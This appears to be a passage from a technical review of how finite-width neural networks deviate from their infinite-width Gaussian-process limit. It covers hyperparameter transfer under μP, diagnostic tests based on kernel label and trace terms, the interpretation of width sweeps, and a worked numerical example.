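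The main source of error in the experiments differs from that in the solvable example. In the solvable example, the variance is larger than the correction to the mean by a factor of order $P$. In the large experiments, averaging several narrow networks helped less than training a single wide one, so the larger part of the narrow networks' error was systematic. Linear networks on perpendicular inputs are therefore a poor guide to which correction dominates in practice.

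### Learning the same targets at finite and infinite width

Agreement between particular networks leaves open whether an infinitely wide mean-field network can learn targets that no network of moderate size could. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that it cannot, in a specific sense. They consider targets $y$ defined on all strings of $d$ bits, and networks of fixed depth. Under mean-field scaling, the outputs of random networks are of order $1/\sqrt N$, so the probability that a random network fits a given target is exponentially small in $N$. The rate defines the reduced entropy of the target,

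$$\mathcal S(\varepsilon)=\limsup_{N\to\infty}\,-\frac1N\log\Pr\big[\text{mean squared error}\le\varepsilon\big],$$

a cost per hidden unit. Up to some slack in the accuracy, the following are equivalent for a family of targets as $d$ grows:

- The infinitely wide Bayesian network learns the target from a number of random examples polynomial in $d$.
- A Bayesian network of polynomial width learns it from polynomially many examples.
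- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes it to vanishing error.
- Its reduced entropy is polynomial in $d$.

Vaintrob and Hänni turn an infinitely wide network into a small one by sampling polynomially many of its units. The eigenvalues of each layer's kernel sum to at most 1, so at most $1/\lambda_0$ of them exceed a cutoff $\lambda_0$. The construction preserves how the units behave along the corresponding directions and replaces the rest with fresh random noise from the prior. The small network's output then stays close to the original's on all $2^d$ inputs. To go from a small accurate network to a wide one, they replace each unit with many slightly noisy copies. A wide random network then has a large enough chance of landing near this solution that the reduced entropy is polynomial.

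Under standard scaling, by contrast, the infinite-width limit needs more than polynomially many examples to learn parities (whether a chosen subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones), although small networks can compute them. Adding a few terms in $1/N$ does not fix this. Dmitry and Lauren point out in *Mean field sequence* that such corrections work only where the Gaussian process already performs well.

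The theorem assumes a bounded activation and a Bayesian learner, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training algorithms find the solutions it describes. The degree of the polynomials depends on depth. Widths of $10P$ and $P^3$ would both satisfy the theorem, so the theorem cannot replace an estimate of the correction for a particular network.

### Hyperparameters that transfer across widths

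Engineers already rely on agreement across widths when they tune large models. They search for a good learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a wide one, which takes far less compute than searching on the wide network. This works under μP but generally not under standard scaling, where the best learning rate changes with width.

First-order corrections provide a simple explanation. Let $x$ be a hyperparameter such as the logarithm of the learning rate, and suppose that the final loss has an expansion

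$$\mathcal L(x,N)=\mathcal L_0(x)+\frac1N\mathcal L_1(x)+\dots$$

If $x_\infty$ minimises $\mathcal L_0$, the best value at width $N$ is

$$x_N\approx x_\infty-\frac{\mathcal L_1'(x_\infty)}{N\,\mathcal L_0''(x_\infty)}.$$

*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) uses an expansion of this kind and identifies the $1/N$ shift as one of two main sources of error in hyperparameter transfer, along with the spacing of the grid of values that engineers try. The shift has little effect because the loss is flat near its minimum. Using $x_N$ on a very wide network increases its loss by about $\frac12\mathcal L_0''\,(x_N-x_\infty)^2$, which is of order $1/N^2$, while the narrow network's loss differs from the infinite-width value by order $1/N$. Making the narrow network four times as wide therefore reduces the gap between its loss and the limit by a factor of about four, and reduces the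 loss added by transferring its hyperparameter by a factor of about sixteen.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) uses this comparison to define fast transfer. If the gap in the best loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ and the gap in the best hyperparameter as $N^{-\beta}$ (here $\alpha$ is an exponent, not the load), transfer is fast when $\beta>\alpha/2$. The same condition determines whether, for a fixed computing budget, a grid search on a small model followed by transfer works better than a direct search on the large one. An ordinary $1/N$ expansion has $\alpha=\beta=1$ and satisfies the condition easily. But the paper constructs simple examples in which transfer is not fast, so a well-defined infinite-width limit does not guarantee fast transfer.

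*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also uses first-order theory to derive an optimal ratio of depth to width, beyond which the theory stops describing the network well. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, move that optimum towards deeper networks. A designer can then keep the ratio fixed while scaling up. However, the ratio does not depend on $P$, and the expansion of the loss above also holds the training data fixed while $N$ grows. Large language models train on far more tokens than they have units in any layer, so these arguments don't show that the first few terms should be accurate for such models.

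Yet the best learning rate transfers across widths even far outside the range where the series in $1/N$ should work. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) studies networks whose width is comparable to the input dimension, so the corrections are not small. Its theory can be solved without expanding in $1/N$, and it reproduces how the best learning rate depends on width under both scalings. Under the scaling that leads to a fixed tangent kernel, the best learning rate rises with width because wider networks learn features more slowly. Under μP, the strength of feature learning stays constant and the best learning rate hardly changes.

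This suggests that transfer needs much less than an accurate prediction of the loss. If finite width adds the same amount to the loss at every learning rate, the best learning rate does not change, however large the amount. Why real networks should come close to this is still unclear. Yang and Hu, who introduced μP, conjectured that the main reason is feature learning in the infinite-width limit. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) makes part of the theory rigorous and also describes work that looks for an explanation in the curvature of the loss. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count μP among the field's successes but list eliminating hyperparameters among its open problems. A full explanation would have to show why the best learning rate depends so weakly on width at loads where the loss depends on it more strongly.

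## Testing whether the approximation holds for a given network

The kernel matrix and the labels are enough to rule out first-order theory for a particular network, but only trained networks can confirm it. A full test therefore begins with a calculation and ends with experiments:

1. Compute $K$ on the training set, using the real network's weight and bias variances, and form $\Gamma=K+\sigma^2I$.
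2. Compute the two parts of the kernel-scale estimate separately:
$$\text{label term}=\frac LN\,y^{\mathsf T}\Gamma^{-1}K\Gamma^{-1}y,\qquad \text{trace term}=\frac LN\operatorname{tr}(K\Gamma^{-1}).$$
3. If either term is not small (0.1 is a reasonable limit), do not trust a first-order correction, even if the two terms cancel.
4. Train or sample networks at several widths with $P$ fixed, and compare their average predictions and their variances with the Gaussian-process values.
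5. Repeat the comparison at several values of $P$ with $N$ fixed, up to the dataset size of interest.

Small details of the architecture matter in the first step. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) studies networks in which only the readout weights are trained. At a width of 1,024, adding biases with a variance of just 0.0025 increased the finite-width correction on the training set by 31%.

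### Why both terms must be small

To first order, the kernel scale shifts by the label term minus the trace term. This formula comes from linear networks and is only a guide for nonlinear ones, whose kernels can also change shape.

A small difference between two large terms does not show that the approximation holds. In a linear network, the label term also equals, to within $L/N$, the first-order growth of the last hidden layer's kernel along the direction $\tilde y=\Gamma^{-1}y$. If the label term is 0.8, the hidden layer has changed a great deal, regardless of how the scale of the outputs has changed.

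The two terms also limit the error of the estimate itself. First-order theory ignores the curvature of the log-likelihood $\ell(s)$, and the resulting relative error is roughly the size of

$$\frac{2L}{N}\,\ell''(1)=\frac LN\Big(\operatorname{tr}\big[(K\Gamma^{-1})^2\big]-2\,\tilde y^{\mathsf T}K\Gamma^{-1}K\tilde y\Big).$$

The eigenvalues of $K\Gamma^{-1}$ lie between 0 and 1, so this quantity lies between minus twice the label term and the trace term. The neglected curvature is small when both terms are small, but it usually remains when they are large and cancel each other.

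The limit of 0.1 comes from the exact solution for one hidden layer without label noise. For $r=4$ and a label term of 0.1, the first-order formula overstates the shift by about 9%. The series stops converging at a label term of about 0.29.

If the layers have different widths, the sum of the inverse widths replaces $L/N$, as in Zavatone-Veth and colleagues' formula for linear networks. For example, three layers of 1,000, 10 and 1,000 units give 0.102, the same as 102 layers of 1,000 units. If the network has several outputs, the label term becomes a matrix with one row and one column per output, and the test uses its largest eigenvalue.

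For untrained networks, *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* proves that, under a condition on the kernel matrix, the transport distance between the network's outputs at $P$ inputs and their Gaussian limit is at most a constant times $\sqrt{P/N}$. The bound is informative only if the width $N$ is much larger than the number of inputs.

### Reading a width sweep

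Let $\bar f_N(x)$ be the output of a network of width $N$, averaged over the posterior. The natural measure of disagreement is the squared difference from the Gaussian-process mean, averaged over test inputs:

$$D(N)=\Big\langle\big(\bar f_N(x)-\bar f_{\text{GP}}(x)\big)^2\Big\rangle_x.$$

If the first-order term dominates, the difference is proportional to $1/N$ and $D$ falls as $1/N^2$, giving a line of slope $-2$ on a log-log plot. Observing this slope confirms the first-order regime only at the $P$ tested. A stricter test also subtracts the computed first-order correction. The remaining difference should be of order $1/N^2$, so its square should fall as $1/N^4$.

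| Result of the sweep | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Slope of $-2$ at all widths | First-order regime at this $P$ |
| Slope of $-2$ only at the larger widths | Higher-order terms matter at the smaller widths |
| $D$ levels off at large $N$ | Sampling noise, too large a step size or the wrong kernel |
| Slope of $-2$, but subtracting the correction does not help | An error in the computed correction |

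The slope of $-2$ applies to averaged predictions. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) compares network outputs on 128 samples with a reference averaged over many wide networks. The typical difference fell as $1/\sqrt N$ throughout training, so its square fell only as $1/N$, as expected for individual networks whose outputs fluctuate around a fixed limit. Individual samples from a Bayesian posterior do not converge to the mean, because the posterior variance remains nonzero at infinite width.

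Averaging over $M$ independent samples leaves an error with variance $v/M$, where $v$ is the posterior variance, and this error adds to $D$. Naveh and colleagues found that this error was the largest source of statistical error in their experiments with convolutional networks. They estimated it from repeated runs and subtracted it from some of their results.

The number of samples needed can be very large. In the two-point example with equal labels, the correction to the mean is $-0.211/N$ and the posterior variance is about 0.35. Reducing the noise in $D$ to the size of the signal therefore takes about 78,000 independent samples at $N=100$ and 7.8 million at $N=1000$. Computing two independent averages and multiplying their differences from the Gaussian process, instead of squaring one difference, removes the bias but not the random scatter.

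### What the published sweeps found

Naveh and colleagues' main sweep used 110 training examples in 16 dimensions, a noise level of 0.2 and networks with one hidden layer. Above about 500 units, the slope approached $-2$ for both ReLU and quadratic activations. Below about 100 units, adding the first-order correction made the predictions worse. These widths correspond to loads of about 0.2 and 1.1, but the sweep used only one value of $P$, so it cannot show whether the load determines these thresholds.

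They also trained deep convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images. With 10 training images the slope reached $-2$, but with 1,000 images it reached only $-1.77$ at the largest number of channels. The two experiments also used different bias variances, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference in slope.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measured the hidden kernels instead of the predictions. In linear networks with two hidden layers trained on 5,000 MNIST images, the kernels' distance from their infinite-width values fell as $1/N$ and was twice as large in the second layer as in the first. The images had only $10\times10$ pixels, so $\operatorname{tr}(K\Gamma^{-1})$ could not exceed 100 despite the 5,000 examples.

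They then studied bottlenecks in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 1,000 images. When they widened the first and third layers but kept the second narrow, only the first layer's kernel approached its infinite-width value. The deviations in the narrow second layer and the wide third layer stayed roughly constant. When they widened all three layers together, all three deviations fell roughly as $1/N$. A width sweep therefore has to widen every hidden layer.

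Yaida's accuracy curves for MNIST also cover several widths and training-set sizes, averaged over ten random training sets for each size. However, Yaida calculated them from the first-order formula and did not train finite networks, so they do not test where the formula holds.

More recent experiments vary the dataset size $P$ at fixed width. Baglioni and colleagues sampled networks with 200 units per layer, using up to 500 examples. The infinite-width predictions became less accurate as $P$ increased, and at the larger sizes they were inaccurate even for shallow networks. This is direct evidence that a width adequate for a small dataset can be inadequate for a larger one.

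Another experiment appears to support the opposite conclusion. In *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025) used gradient descent to train networks with two hidden layers of only 30 units each on handwritten digits, CIFAR images and simulated particle-detector data. They trained 150 networks at each dataset size, and some experiments used 2,000 examples, or 67 per unit of width. The average test loss was close to the infinite-width prediction and varied with $P$ in a similar way.

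This does not show that the infinite-width theory predicts the outputs of such narrow networks, because many different sets of predictions have the same average loss. The variation in loss between networks was also of the same order of magnitude as at infinite width, but Elsharkawy and colleagues report that finite width can substantially change how that variation scales with $P$.

A power law fitted to a sweep over $N$ and $P$ at one regularisation strength need not hold at another. In *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, the correction fell almost exactly as $1/N$ at both regularisation strengths tested, but its dependence on the number of examples changed from $P^{-0.66}$ with weak regularisation to $P^{0.41}$ with strong regularisation. One possible reason is that the correction first rises and then falls with $P$, as in Naveh and colleagues' calculation, and that stronger regularisation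 moves the peak to larger $P$.

### How a test can mislead

A sweep should report both the mean and the variance of the predictions. The most common mistake is to check only the mean. In a linear network with little label noise, the mean agrees with the Gaussian process at almost any width, even when the variance is far off.

Comparing only average errors can miss finite-width effects. In Baglioni and colleagues' experiments with ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs, the finite-width and infinite-width error curves crossed at about three hidden layers for some dataset sizes, so a test at that depth alone would have found nearly perfect agreement. In their ten-class experiment with convolutional networks, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate width, so a narrower and a wider network could have the same accuracy. On CIFAR, Elsharkawy and colleagues found that raising the biases' learning rate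 above the weights' sharply increased the relative variation between finite networks but barely changed the average loss.

Agreement is also uninformative if the task is too easy, because two methods that both learn the target almost perfectly will make similar predictions whether or not the theory is right. Naveh and colleagues avoided this by using a quadratic target with 136 unknown coefficients and only 110 examples. The networks' average output was much closer to the Gaussian-process prediction than to the true target, so the agreement was evidence for the theory. Any sweep can include this comparison without training more networks.

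The sampling may also not have converged, as on the long plateaus in Baglioni and colleagues' deep ReLU networks. A form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo left the plateau after a few hundred steps, though its steps are much longer. The choice of algorithm can matter on small problems too. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) reports that, for a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, a Langevin sampler with an accept-or-reject step converged more reliably than one based on stochastic gradients.

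Naveh and colleagues checked convergence by averaging the outputs of 500 runs over time windows of different lengths. The variance of these averages fell in inverse proportion to the length of the window, as it should if the runs are sampling a single stable distribution. But this check cannot detect a plateau that outlasts every run. Starting from different initial weights and using more than one algorithm reduces the risk of missing such a plateau, though no finite run can rule it out.

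The learning rate needs to be checked separately at each width. In Naveh and colleagues' experiments, a learning rate of 0.003 worked for narrower networks but caused strong oscillations at 1,000 units or more. The squared difference then stopped following its trend, which someone could easily mistake for a failure of the theory.

An approximation that works for a few inputs may still fail for a large training set. Yaida compared the first-order prediction of the output distribution for a single MNIST image with the outputs of a million random networks at each width. The two agreed well at widths down to about 10 for linear networks and 30 for ReLU networks. In Naveh and colleagues' experiment with 110 training examples, the expected slope appeared only above 500 units. The two tests measure different things, but the width needed in the second could not have been predicted from the first.

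For ReLU and leaky ReLU, a test with one input can be even less informative, because the average kernel between an input and itself has no finite-width correction. Guillen and colleagues also confirmed this in simulations. If only the diagonal of the kernel matrix were checked, a very narrow network would appear to be at the infinite-width limit already.

Tests on untrained networks also mostly measure typical outputs, whereas training can select very atypical ones. *Beyond NNGP* estimates the probabilities of large outputs by sampling ten million random networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256. It has no estimate where none of the sampled networks produced a large enough output. So even if histograms of typical outputs match closely, the part of the prior that matters for training remains largely untested.

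### A worked example

Take a network with $L=3$ hidden layers of $N=2{,}000$ units, $P=1{,}000$ training examples with labels of $\pm1$, and noise level $\sigma^2=0.1$. Suppose the kernel is 1 between each input and itself, so the eigenvalues of $K$ add up to 1,000. Let them fall into three groups, with the squared length of the label vector divided among the groups as shown:

| Number of eigenvalues | Size of each | Squared length of $y$ | Part of $y^{\mathsf T}\Gamma^{-1}K\Gamma^{-1}y$ | Part of $\operatorname{tr}(K\Gamma^{-1})$ |
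|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 600 | 9 | 10 |
| 90 | 3 | 210 | 66 | 87 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 190 | 475 | 450 |
| Total: 1,000 | | 1,000 | 550 | 547 |

For an eigenvalue $\kappa$, the fourth column is the squared length times $\kappa/(\kappa+\sigma^2)^2$, and the fifth is the number of eigenvalues times $\kappa/(\kappa+\sigma^2)$. Multiplying the column totals by $L/N=0.0015$ gives a label term and a trace term that both round to 0.82 and differ by only 0.004.

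The predicted shift of 0.004 is small only because two terms nearly cancel, so it doesn't show that this network is close to its infinite-width limit. Each term is eight times the threshold of 0.1, and moving 30 units of squared length (3% of the total) from the middle group to the last raises the predicted shift to 0.10. For a linear network with this spectrum, first-order theory also predicts that the last hidden layer's kernel grows by 82% along $\tilde y$, which is far too much for a small correction.

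The 900 small eigenvalues contribute most of both terms. Each equals the noise level, so the network half learns the corresponding component. Assuming more noise reduces their contribution, but even at $\sigma^2=1$ the trace term is 0.24. At the original noise level, both terms fall below 0.1 only at widths above about 16,500.

A pilot experiment on 50 of these examples would probably miss the problem. The trace of $K\Gamma^{-1}$ cannot exceed the number of examples, so the trace term would be at most 0.075 whatever the images looked like. A width sweep with 50 examples could therefore give a slope of exactly $-2$ without establishing whether the approximation holds for the network trained on all 1,000.

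First-order theory is not reliable for this network at $N=2{,}000$. The plain infinite-width prediction could still be accurate, because the rescaling equation gives a kernel scale of 1.003 without assuming that the two terms are small. That equation is itself an approximation for a nonlinear network, so the result justifies running the experiment but does not replace it. The decisive test is to compare the mean and variance of the Gaussian process with those of sampled networks of 2,000 units trained on all 1,000 examples.
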